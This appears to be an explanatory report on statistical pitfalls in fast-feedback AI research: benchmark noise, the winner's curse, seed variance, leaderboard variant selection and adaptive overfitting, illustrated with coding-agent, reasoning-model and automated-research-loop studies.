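# False positives and proxy overfitting in fast-feedback AI research

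## What fast-feedback research is and how its gains are measured

Fast-feedback research is a way of improving artificial intelligence (AI) systems by trial and measurement. A researcher makes a change, runs a cheap test that returns a score within minutes or hours, and keeps the change if the score rises. Much of the work on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, proceeds this way. The score is called a proxy metric because it stands in for something researchers care about more but cannot measure as quickly, such as how useful a model will be to working programmers. A gain is false if the score rises but the ability it is meant to measure stays the same.

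Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across trillions of tokens. Post-training covers all later changes to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The usual methods are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers; preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers; and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to attempts that a grader accepts. A scaffold, or harness, is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns a model into an agent, a program that can work through many steps, such as opening files, editing them and running tests. Adding a scaffold does not change the weights.

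### One turn of the loop

*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reduces the cycle to four steps: change the code, launch experiments, read the results, and choose what to do next. A minimal working example is Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), in which an AI agent does all four without supervision. The agent edits the single file that holds the training code, perhaps changing the model's shape or learning rate, then trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). Evaluation code that the agent is told not to modify computes a single score, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of held-out text, where lower is better. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and discards it otherwise, then tries another. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour and 100 in a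 night.

This is an automated research loop, but people run the same cycle by hand, and it can be applied to scaffolds as well as training code. *TDAD* (2026) describes a loop that improves a tool meant to stop coding agents from breaking working software. In each round, an agent made one change to the tool's instructions or code, and the loop scored the result on 5 to 25 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method) built from real bug reports in Python projects. Fifteen rounds yielded four accepted changes, the most useful of which cut the instructions from 107 lines to 20. The share of tasks solved rose from 12% to 60%, or 48 percentage points. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a rise that big, but each task is worth 4 points in a 25-task test and 20 points in a 5-task test, so the scores are weak evidence about the smaller changes along the way.

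### What a turn costs

How much a turn costs and how long its score takes depend on what the researcher changes. Editing a scaffold requires no training, but the developer pays a model provider to run the agent through the test again. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that human reviewers checked, cost between $715 and $935 with each of three leading models. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles data on AI, cut the time for a pass to between 62 and 73 minutes on one 32-core machine, though with older models and generous usage limits from the providers. Developers can spend less by running fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of $163 for a run over 50 of them, and from 8 cents to $32 for a single task, depending on the model and the scaffold.

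The fullest public accounts of training runs are of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports how long each stage took, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). The training rows below combine these figures for the reasoning version with 32 billion weights, using the price of $2 per GPU-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes.

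| What the researcher changes | One run | Approximate cost | Wait for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks | $715–935 | about an hour |
| Post-training: preference optimization | 661 GPU-hours | $1,300 | about 10 hours on 64 GPUs |
| Post-training: reinforcement learning | 96,000 GPU-hours | $190,000 | about 5 days |
| Pretraining | 1.05 million GPU-hours | $2.1 million | about 45 days |

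Frontier models cost far more still. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 246 million GPU-hours and $490 million to train. Training time for frontier models has also grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI projects that, if this trend continues, training time will reach an economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027.

A training run that lasts 45 days is too long to repeat for a hundred variants, so researchers experiment at a small scale and apply what they learn to larger models, in pretraining as well as in later stages. To choose a mixture of training data, *LinMix* (2026) used thousands of tiny models, the smallest of which took 0.2 GPU-hours each to train. One run of the largest model for which the mixture was meant took 1,700 GPU-hours, about 8,500 times as much. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or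 fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-weight model. Morrison and colleagues report that a preference-optimization run on a 7-billion-weight model takes 225 to 286 GPU-hours, or roughly four hours on 64 GPUs. *Olmo 3* acknowledges that small base models can score no better than chance on some tasks and differ by so little on others that benchmark noise hides the difference.

Morrison and colleagues put the share of Olmo 3's GPU-hours spent on experimentation at 82%, counting searches over settings, failed runs and trial mixtures of data. The share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 91% for every later stage. In preference optimization, the final runs used 1,947 of 67,269 GPU-hours, so the team spent more than 30 hours on candidates for each hour of final training. Denain and Wu (2026) use company accounts in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*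 to estimate that final runs took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over later periods. The remainder also includes synthetic data and models that were never released, so it overstates spending on experiments. GPU-hours are also a poor measure of the number of decisions made, because a scaffold developer can accept or reject dozens of changes while using very few of them.

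### Baselines, seeds and held-out data

A gain is the difference between a system's score and a baseline score on the same test. The baseline is either the system before the change or a rival method. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, software environments and token limits it uses to run SWE-bench Verified, and models did significantly better, according to the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The models' weights had not changed. Epoch AI re-ran key models and now leaves the old results out of its default graph, because a new model compared with them would get credit for the upgrade.

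Scores also vary by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes its data in random order, and a language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Researchers can run the same system with several seeds to see how much its score varies. If a model's provider doesn't let them set the seed, they can repeat the run instead.

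Researchers fit a model's weights to training data, use scores on a validation set to guide the search, and reserve a held-out set only for checking the result. In *autoresearch*, the text used to compute bits per byte is validation data, because the agent uses that score to choose its next move. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a setup that also has a held-out set. An agent tunes medical models against a primary metric for a set number of rounds, and the test set is used only in a closing phase after the loop ends. A dataset's role depends on how researchers use it, whatever its name, so a developer who tries 30 prompts on SWE-bench Verified and keeps the best has used a test set as a validation set.

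*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual research cycle for using a single score both to guide the search and to certify its result. It cites an analysis of MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, in which agents search by validation score and submit the solution that scores best. The agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had submitted whichever of their solutions did best on the hidden test. Some of that gap arises because choosing by the hidden test favors solutions that did well on it by chance. But the gap also shows that the validation score often failed to identify the best solution an agent had already found.

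### Two ways for a gain to be false

In an invented example, a coding agent solves 300 of 500 benchmark tasks, or 60%. Its developer adds a line to the prompt telling it to reproduce each bug before trying to fix it, and the agent then solves 310, or 62%. The change takes ten minutes to write, and the new score arrives an hour later. The developer must decide whether the gain of 2 percentage points reflects a real improvement in the agent.

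The 2-point gain may be due to chance. Suppose the agent always solves or always fails 400 of the tasks, and the other 100 are toss-ups. The difference between two runs of the *same* prompt has a standard deviation of √(2 × 100 × ¼), or about 7 tasks, so the second run will beat the first by 10 tasks or more about 9% of the time. If the new line does nothing, the 2 points are a false positive, meaning a measured improvement with no real effect even on the metric itself. The gain is unlikely to recur on a fresh run or on fresh data.

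Or the line may help, but only on tasks like these. The benchmark's projects have good test suites, and its bug reports often include a snippet that triggers the fault, so an agent told to reproduce the bug first can do so easily. The 2-point gain would persist if the comparison were run ten times, and it would also appear on new bug reports from the same projects. But if a company deployed the agent on software with hardly any tests, mostly to add features, the line would make no difference. This is proxy overfitting, where the improvement on the proxy metric is real but does not carry over to wider capability.

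The third possibility is that reproducing a fault before repairing it is a good habit for an agent. If so, the gain is general and the developer was right to keep the line.

The score is 62% in all three cases, and only further measurement can tell them apart. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance. With the toss-ups above, five runs of each prompt would make a 2-point difference fairly clear, but those ten passes would cost between $7,000 and $9,000 at June 2026 prices, so developers have reason to look for something cheaper. One such method, from Shi and colleagues, stops a run once a classifier can predict the outcome with enough confidence. On SWE-bench Verified, it saves 26% of the agent's steps and shifts each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. That shift is tolerable for ranking agents whose scores are far apart, but it makes a 2-point edit harder to judge.

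Repeating a measurement does not reveal proxy overfitting. Detecting that requires tasks of a different kind. A borderline case is a gain that recurs on the same 500 tasks but disappears on new ones from the same source, for example because the prompt mentions a file that matters in a handful of the 500. This report counts such a gain as a false positive because the 500 tasks are a sample used to estimate success on tasks of that kind.

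In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026) set coding agents to speed up a particle physics program that finds all the points within a fixed distance of one another. One agent produced a version 27.8% faster than the one it started from. A later audit found that its rearranged arithmetic had changed which points near the distance limit counted as neighbours, an error the original tests had missed. Repeating the timings would not have exposed the error, because the program did run faster. After a second agent fixed it, the program was still 25.7% faster than the starting version, so most of the gain was sound. The record of kept and rejected experiments makes it possible to establish this.

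These errors affect more than a single decision, because estimates of how much progress research effort produces rely on measured gains. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about 3x a year, with a range from 2x to 6x, so reaching a given level of performance takes roughly a third as much computation as it did a year before. Forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development need a related figure, the research returns r, which relates growth in the efficiency of AI software to growth in research effort. If some of the measured improvement is false, the effort produced less progress than the figures imply, and forecasts based on those figures contain the same error. A false gain can come from picking the best of many noisy runs, using one test repeatedly, having test answers in the training data, comparing against a weak baseline, using a faulty grader, or testing on a model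 or task too small or narrow to represent the real one.

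## Picking the best of many noisy runs

A developer who tries many changes and keeps the one with the highest score will usually see a gain, even if none of the changes does anything. Luck affects every score, and the highest of many is usually one that luck raised, so it tends to overestimate the change's real effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the lot. The size of the overestimate depends on how much scores vary by chance and how many the developer chose from.

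### How much a score moves by chance

A pass rate is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks. Suppose an agent has probability p of solving a task drawn at random from a large supply of similar tasks, and it attempts n of them. The standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from p, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The score of an agent that solves 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The score of a model that solves half of 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

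This figure includes the effect of chance on which tasks ended up in the test. Rerunning an agent on the same tasks doesn't show that effect, because tasks that the agent always solves or always fails don't change the score between runs. If 100 of 500 tasks are toss-ups, as in the invented example of the bug-reproducing prompt, scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, while the formula gives 2.2 points at a pass rate of 60%. Rerunning averages away only the variation between runs. A hundred runs over 30 math problems would give a very precise score on those problems but only a vague idea of how the model would do on the next 30.

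### The best of N worthless variants

Suppose a developer tests N variants, each exactly as good as the baseline, and let σ be the standard deviation of a single score. The chance that one variant scores less than xσ above the baseline is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution, so the chance that all N do is Φ(x) raised to the power N. Averaging over that distribution gives the expected lead of the best variant, in units of σ:

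c(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the normal density. The last column of the table uses σ = 1.2 points, a typical value for coding agents.

| Variants tried | Expected lead of the best | Lead if σ is 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.9 points |

The best of a hundred variants with no real improvement shows a 3-point gain on average, and the best of ten shows nearly half the false gain of the best of a thousand.

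A loop that keeps any edit that beats the current record selects more gradually. If no edit has any effect, edit number k sets a new record with probability 1/(k + 1), since the baseline and the k edits are all equally likely to have the highest score. Over 100 edits, the number Karpathy expects *autoresearch* to try in a night, these probabilities add up to 4.2. The log would show about four accepted improvements, two of them in the first ten experiments, and then a long plateau, much as it would for real progress with diminishing returns.

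Variants usually do differ in quality. If their true effects have a standard deviation of τ around zero, measured scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of N leads the baseline by c(N) times that. On average only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the lead is real. The winner's curse is what remains:

c(N) · σ²/√(τ² + σ²)

With 100 variants, σ = 1.2 and τ = 1, the winner scores 3.9 points above the baseline, but its true improvement is only 1.6 points. Choosing it was still the right decision, but reporting a 3.9-point improvement would be a mistake.

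N is also easy to undercount, because it includes every discarded prompt and abandoned setting. It can also include checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. *DyJR* (2026), which compares reinforcement-learning methods over three runs each, scored a checkpoint every 80 steps on the same six benchmarks it reports, without a separate validation set. The last checkpoint scored best in every run, so choosing by score was the same as always taking the last one, but *DyJR* acknowledges that choosing this way can inflate results in general.

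### How many accepted ideas are real

Many loops never rank a hundred variants side by side. They judge each idea as it comes and keep those that pass some threshold. The useful question is then what share of the accepted ideas work, which depends on three numbers. The prior, π, is the share of tested ideas that are good. The power, P, is the chance that a good idea passes the test. The false-alarm rate, α, is the chance that a worthless idea passes. Good ideas that pass make up πP of everything tested, and worthless ideas that pass make up (1 − π)α, so

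share real = πP / (πP + (1 − π)α)

Suppose 10% of 1,000 ideas are good, and a test has a power of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The test accepts 50 of the 100 good ideas and 45 of the 900 worthless ones, so 53% of the accepted ideas are good. If only 2% of the ideas are good, the same test accepts 10 of the 20 good ones and 49 of the 980 worthless ones, so 17% of the accepted ideas are good.

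These assumptions are optimistic for a typical fast loop. When a single run has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between one run of the old version and one of the new has a standard deviation of 1.7. To hold false alarms to 5%, the developer must reject any rise below 2.8 points, and the test then reaches a power of 0.5 only for ideas truly worth at least 2.8 points. An idea worth 1 point would pass only 15% of the time, and when it did, it would look at least 2.8 times as good as it is. A developer who keeps any rise at all accepts the 1-point idea 72% of the time, but also accepts half of the worthless ones. If 10% of the ideas tried are worth 1 point and the rest are worthless, only 14% of the ideas that developer keeps are real improvements.

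Researchers often compare averages without a threshold. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues of Atari 100k, a suite of video games used to compare learning algorithms. Comparing average scores from five runs per game gave a false-alarm rate above 50%, and several widely cited improvements disappeared or reversed once the researchers accounted for uncertainty.

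Fast, inexpensive tests may lower the prior chance that a tested idea works. An idea is worth testing when its chance of success times the value of success justifies the time and money the test takes. If a test takes a week, only ideas with a good argument behind them are worth testing, but if it takes ten minutes and a few dollars, almost any idea is. An agent that has to propose 100 edits a night will also try weaker ideas than a person who proposes two a week, and each good edit it finds leaves one fewer to find. This argument from incentives is hard to check because noisy tests don't reveal the prior in a real loop.

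However, cheaper tests also let developers repeat runs. If the prior falls from 10% to 2%, a developer can restore the 53% share by cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.9%, which takes about twice as many runs per idea to do without losing power. A tenfold drop in the price of a test leaves plenty of room for this, so cheap tests make accepted ideas less reliable only if developers use all the savings to test more ideas.

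### Measured variation in coding agents

The best figures on how much coding-agent scores vary between runs come from *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Allen Institute for AI that trained open coding agents and scored them on SWE-bench Verified. The team evaluated 78 conditions with three seeds each, 234 runs in all. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. Coding-agent papers typically report improvements of 1 to 3 points, so many of these improvements are no larger than the noise.

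One of the project's own experiments shows how a single seed can mislead. To find out how much of a long training example it could cut off, the team compared sets of examples that differed in the fraction of each example that fit into the model's context. With two seeds, the best fraction was 0.95. With the third, it was 0.92, and 0.95 scored 2.2 points worse. A team that had run only the third seed would have chosen 0.92 and had a 2-point result to justify it.

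Shen and colleagues advise running at least three seeds, and more when the expected gain is below 3 points. They suggest dividing each gain by the run-to-run standard deviation and treating the gain as preliminary if the ratio is below 2. Their estimates of how many seeds this requires are less dependable. They list about 15 seeds for a 1-point effect, but their formula beside the list gives about 6. The formula also ignores noise in the baseline, and accounting for that noise would double its result.

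The median of 1.2 is probably a little low as well. A standard deviation computed from three runs is below the true value more often than not. If scores follow a normal distribution, its median is about 83% of the true value, which would put the typical spread nearer 1.4 points. *CRAX* (2026) found the same problem when it compared results from 3 seeds and 20 seeds on simulated control tasks. On two tasks the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to have similar scores and later runs did not match them.

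### Measured variation in post-training

Math benchmarks for reasoning models are much smaller than SWE-bench Verified, and their scores vary more. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models 20 times each, changing only the sampling seed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and by up to 13 on the 40 problems of AMC'23. In a larger comparison, models built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, had standard deviations of 3.3 to 7.7 points over ten AIME'24 runs each, but below 2 points on a 500-problem test. Moving one model between computing clusters with different GPUs also shifted its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

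The team then retested published claims with ten seeds per model. Open-RS, a set of three models that others had trained further with reinforcement learning, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several math benchmarks. In the retest, its models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the model they started from, and none of the differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, another model trained from the same starting point, scored 37.0% and kept its lead on AIME'25. Ten runs were enough to tell a gain of 8 points from a gain of 1 or 2, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for tests this small.

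Those reruns held the weights fixed. Post-training adds more randomness, because the same recipe produces a different model with each seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models under each of two reward objectives and measured how much their behavior depended on their written reasoning. Under the objective that rewarded accuracy, the three runs gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each effect was statistically significant relative to that run's own controls, but the sign changed with the seed. A significance test over many prompts can establish how one trained model behaves, but not whether retraining with the same recipe would reproduce that behavior.

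*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports one effect that persists across random seeds and one that doesn't. It tests a modification of GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, on AIME problems. The table gives the modified algorithm's lead in the chance of solving a problem in one attempt and in the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training seed | Lead with one attempt | Lead with 256 attempts |
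|---|---|---|
| 42 (main experiment) | +1.0 points | +4.4 points |
| 7 | −0.1 points | +3.4 points |
| 123 | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |

The single-attempt gain averages 0.1 points over the three seeds, so there is no sign of a real effect. The gain over 256 attempts holds up, but it averages 3.4 points, compared with 4.4 in the main experiment. The main seed was the most favorable of the three on both measures. This can easily happen even if no one chose the seed for its result, but a reader who saw only that seed would overestimate both gains.

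Picking the best seed matters little when the gain is much larger than the spread between seeds. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve Sudoku puzzles from images, reports overall accuracies of 0.586, 0.579 and 0.581 over three seeds. On one group of puzzles, its lead over a rival method was 0.176, while the spread between seeds was only 0.012. Choosing the first seed, which was the best of the three, could have added only about 0.01 to that lead.

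How many seeds a researcher needs therefore depends on the ratio of σ to the gain, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, turns into a budget. At its measured standard deviation of about 5 points between training runs, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. These counts match the standard formula for comparing two averages with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, where n is the number of runs of each version and δ is the true gain:

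n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

With the σ of 1.2 points that Shen and colleagues measured, the same formula gives 3 runs of each version to detect a difference of 3 points, 6 to detect 2 points and 23 to detect 1 point. According to the guide, σ must be the spread between independent runs. The spread across prompts within one evaluation is easier to obtain but gives a meaningless answer.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

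Selection can also inflate scores on a public benchmark if a company tests many versions of a model and publishes one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this on Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the votes into a rating for each model. Companies could test variants anonymously, see the ratings and release whichever variant they preferred, while the ratings of the others stayed private. The team counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

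To measure the effect, the team submitted the same model twice under different labels. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The team also simulated a company that picks the best of many variants, but the paper gives the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Several members of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

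Arena disputed the conclusion, replying that the result depends on the spread between the simulated variants, which was chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, the inflation was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and it faded as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note published with the reply, objects that Singh and colleagues did not separate luck from real differences between variants. It also argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

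The formula for the winner's curse separates the real differences, τ, from the noise, σ. If the published margins on the two identical copies are 95% intervals, σ was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain roughly 20 points by luck. Arena's estimate is lower because more votes make σ smaller. Arena is therefore right that luck alone doesn't explain a gain of 100 points. But even 11 points can move a model past several rivals, since four models scored between the two identical copies.

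Arena changed its rules partly in response. Under its April 2026 policy, companies can still test as many variants as Arena's systems can handle, but Arena marks a score from pre-release testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on the number of variants and a ban on withholding scores. New votes remove the bias from the released model's rating if that rating ends up based mainly on them.

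### Correcting the bias, and what it costs

Developers can get an unbiased estimate of the winner's score by running it again with seeds that played no part in choosing it and averaging the new runs. Including the original score would bias the average, because that score is the reason the variant was chosen. After a search over 100 variants with one run each, five new runs each for the winner and the baseline add only 10% to the compute.

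The cost of detecting a gain rises steeply as the gain gets smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 1-point gain with 23 runs of each version would cost $33,000 to $43,000 at June 2026 prices, if a leading model varied as much as the agents that Shen and colleagues tested. If the change affects training, the developer must also repeat the training. A reinforcement-learning run for the largest Olmo 3 model cost about $190,000, so 99 runs of each of two recipes would cost about $38 million. According to *CRAX*, the first five seeds provide most of the benefit on control tasks, but each further seed costs as much as the first.

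Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built reseeding into an automated research loop that trains spacecraft controllers. Their system runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure σ, the spread of single runs. After the search, it reruns the top few configurations with new seeds and accepts one only if its new average beats the baseline average by at least 2σ. In a rendezvous problem, the accepted controller passed by about 15σ. The system also resets the agent's edits one at a time to find out which ones matter. Five of the nine edits mattered individually. The other four seemed to have no effect when reset one at a time, but resetting them all together made the result worse, so the system kept them. The 2σ rule is strict because σ doesn't shrink as the number of reruns grows. With the variation that Shen and colleagues measured, the rule would require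 a 2.4-point gain and reject most real improvements of 1 or 2 points.

A paired comparison gets more information out of the same number of runs. The developer gives both versions the same tasks and counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solved, so the luck of drawing easy or hard tasks cancels out. In the invented example, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 7 tasks, or 1.4 points. An unpaired test, which treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks, would have a standard error of 3.1 points and need almost five times as many tasks to match the paired one. Pairing requires no additional computing, but the developer needs task-by-task results for the baseline, produced with the same scaffold and settings, which a rival's published average doesn't include. Pairing also doesn't reduce random variation between training runs, so *When Correct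 Solutions Repeat* recommends reporting both paired statistics and several training seeds.

The correction that takes the least compute is to shrink the estimate. If true effects vary around zero with standard deviation τ, and repeated runs of one variant vary with standard deviation σ, the best guess at the winner's real gain is its measured gain multiplied by τ²/(τ² + σ²). With σ = 1.2 and τ = 1 the factor is 0.41, which reduces a measured gain of 3.9 points to 1.6. The developer can estimate τ² by subtracting the variance between repeated runs of one variant from the variance between the scores of all variants. This takes a few reruns and a complete log, including the variants that failed. Shrinking doesn't change which variant ranks first when all have had the same number of runs, so it corrects the reported gain without improving the choice. It also assumes that effects follow a bell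 curve. If 99 edits in 100 do nothing and the last is worth 5 points, multiplying by 0.41 would reduce the estimate of that real gain to about 2 points.

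## Testing again and again on the same data

The formula for the best of N variants assumes that the developer chose all N before seeing any scores. In a fast-feedback loop, the developer or agent sees each score before choosing the next change, so the changes depend on the validation set. Adaptive overfitting is the extra inflation that this dependence produces, and it can be far larger than the winner's curse.

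As an extreme example, suppose a validation set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 500 sheets of random guesses. The best sheet will score about 55% by luck, but the guesser can do better by using all the scores. Reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% gives them slightly more right answers than wrong ones, like the sheets that scored above 50%. If the guesser then answers each question by a majority vote of all 500 sheets, the score will be about 71%. The guesser will still score about 50% on new questions, having learned nothing about the subject.

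### A limit on the damage

How far a score can drift from the truth depends on how many different results the search could have produced. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, count these results as descriptions, such as a list of settings or a record of which attempts succeeded. Suppose each description leads to one particular model, and there are M possible descriptions, fixed before anyone looks at the validation set. If the set has n examples and the score on each lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score of every one of the M models is within

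√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of its true score, the average it would get on unlimited new data from the same source.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. For one model chosen in advance, the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of M models has such a gap is at most M times that. Setting M × 2e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

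With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4.3 points for a single model and 6.4 points for 100 models chosen in advance. Trying more variants therefore raises the limit only slightly if the developer ignores the scores until the end. The limit is much higher for the random guesser, whose final sheet depends on whether each of 500 sheets scored above or below half. That allows 2^500 possible final sheets and raises the limit to 42 points, twice the 21 points that the guesser actually gained. In general, b bits can describe 2^b models, and the limit grows roughly with √(b/n), where n is the number of examples.

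A leaderboard can keep the gap small by revealing fewer bits. Before 2015, machine-learning contests mostly did this by rounding scores or limiting how often a team could submit. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) calls these methods poorly understood heuristics. It proposes the Ladder, which updates a team's displayed score only when a new submission beats the team's previous best, and rounds the score it displays. In a version that announces only whether each submission is a record, the random guesser would learn little. About seven of the 500 sheets would set records, and the pattern of those records takes about 44 bits to describe. The guesser would not learn which of the other sheets scored above half. The Ladder has provable guarantees, withstood simulated attacks and worked well on submission files from a real contest.

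The protection weakens if one participant opens many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the error the organizer will tolerate, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten accounts therefore require about ten times as much data as one, and halving the tolerated error requires about eight times as much.

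### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Most benchmarks have no such protection, and researchers have tuned models against some of them for years, so in theory their scores could be badly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled images that vision researchers had used heavily. They followed the original procedures closely and scored existing models on the new images.

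Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but the models kept almost exactly the same order, and each point of improvement on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had overfitted their models to the old images, the later gains would have shrunk on the new ones. An earlier study of one of the two collections, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), also concluded that tuning against the test error had not caused overfitting, and attributed the lower accuracy to models having trouble with natural variation in images.

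Machine-learning competitions give similar evidence. Kaggle, which hosts them, shows contestants a public leaderboard while they work and ranks them at the end on a separate test set. Bertran and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Roelofs and colleagues that compared the two rankings in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have offered several explanations for this. Mania and colleagues argued in 2019 that the models people submit make very similar predictions, so a thousand submissions may amount to only a few distinct ones. Feldman and colleagues showed the same year that reuse does less damage when each question has many possible answers. The guesser's trick works only when there are two, because ruling out one then reveals the other. Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021 that successful strategies can be described briefly. An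 expert might need only a line or two to write down a winning recipe, such as a known architecture, an optimizer and a few settings, however many scores went into finding it. In that case M is small, and the validation score can't be far from the true one.

### Compressing a search into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested the last explanation with AI agents, because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of an earlier search. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus models on eight tasks, ranging from predicting income from census data to training a small language model. One agent, the explorer, edited a training script in a loop, submitted each trained model and received its validation score. It ran for up to several hundred rounds without seeing the validation examples. Each time the score reached a new high, a second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a prompt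 of at most 64 or 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, tried to rebuild the model from that prompt and the training data alone.

The explorer's validation and held-out scores stayed close together on all eight tasks. The explorers set 41 records, and reproducers working from 32-token prompts came within 5% of the explorer's validation score or beat it on 38 of them. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, reproducers with 16-token prompts matched an explorer's language model that had about 30 non-default settings. Performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when the prompt no longer had room for the batch size and two details of the architecture.

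The 5% criterion is lenient, however. On SST-2, a sentiment classification task, reproducers with an empty prompt reached 91.1% accuracy on held-out data, and the best models found in the project scored about 94%, so an empty prompt would have passed. It would also have passed on the census task, where the scores were 79.2% and about 82%. These two tasks account for 8 of the 38 successes. The gene-expression task is better evidence, because reproducers averaged 61.8% without a prompt and the best models reached about 75%.

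The theorem doesn't guarantee much about the 32-token prompts either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the bound for a prompt of that length is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because it counts every possible string of tokens, though the prompts use a much smaller stock of machine-learning shorthand. The bound also applies only to the reproducer's model, so a close match suggests that the explorer's strategy was simple but doesn't prove that the explorer's score is accurate.

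Their other experiment gives firmer guarantees by restricting what the explorer learns during the search. It uses a version of the Ladder that returns a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the record. With three runs per task, the one-bit explorers' results on held-out data matched or slightly exceeded those of explorers that received full scores in all eight tasks. Agents apparently needed to know which of two quite different strategies was better, and the exact scores added little.

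Here the team limited each search to 50 submissions and 7 records. There are about 14 million ways to place seven records among 50 submissions when the first always counts as one, so with 5,000 examples the basic formula gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 points for the seventh. A sharper inequality for accuracy scores gave these margins for the final models:

| Task | Validation examples | Final accuracy | 95% margin |
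|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Sentence sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

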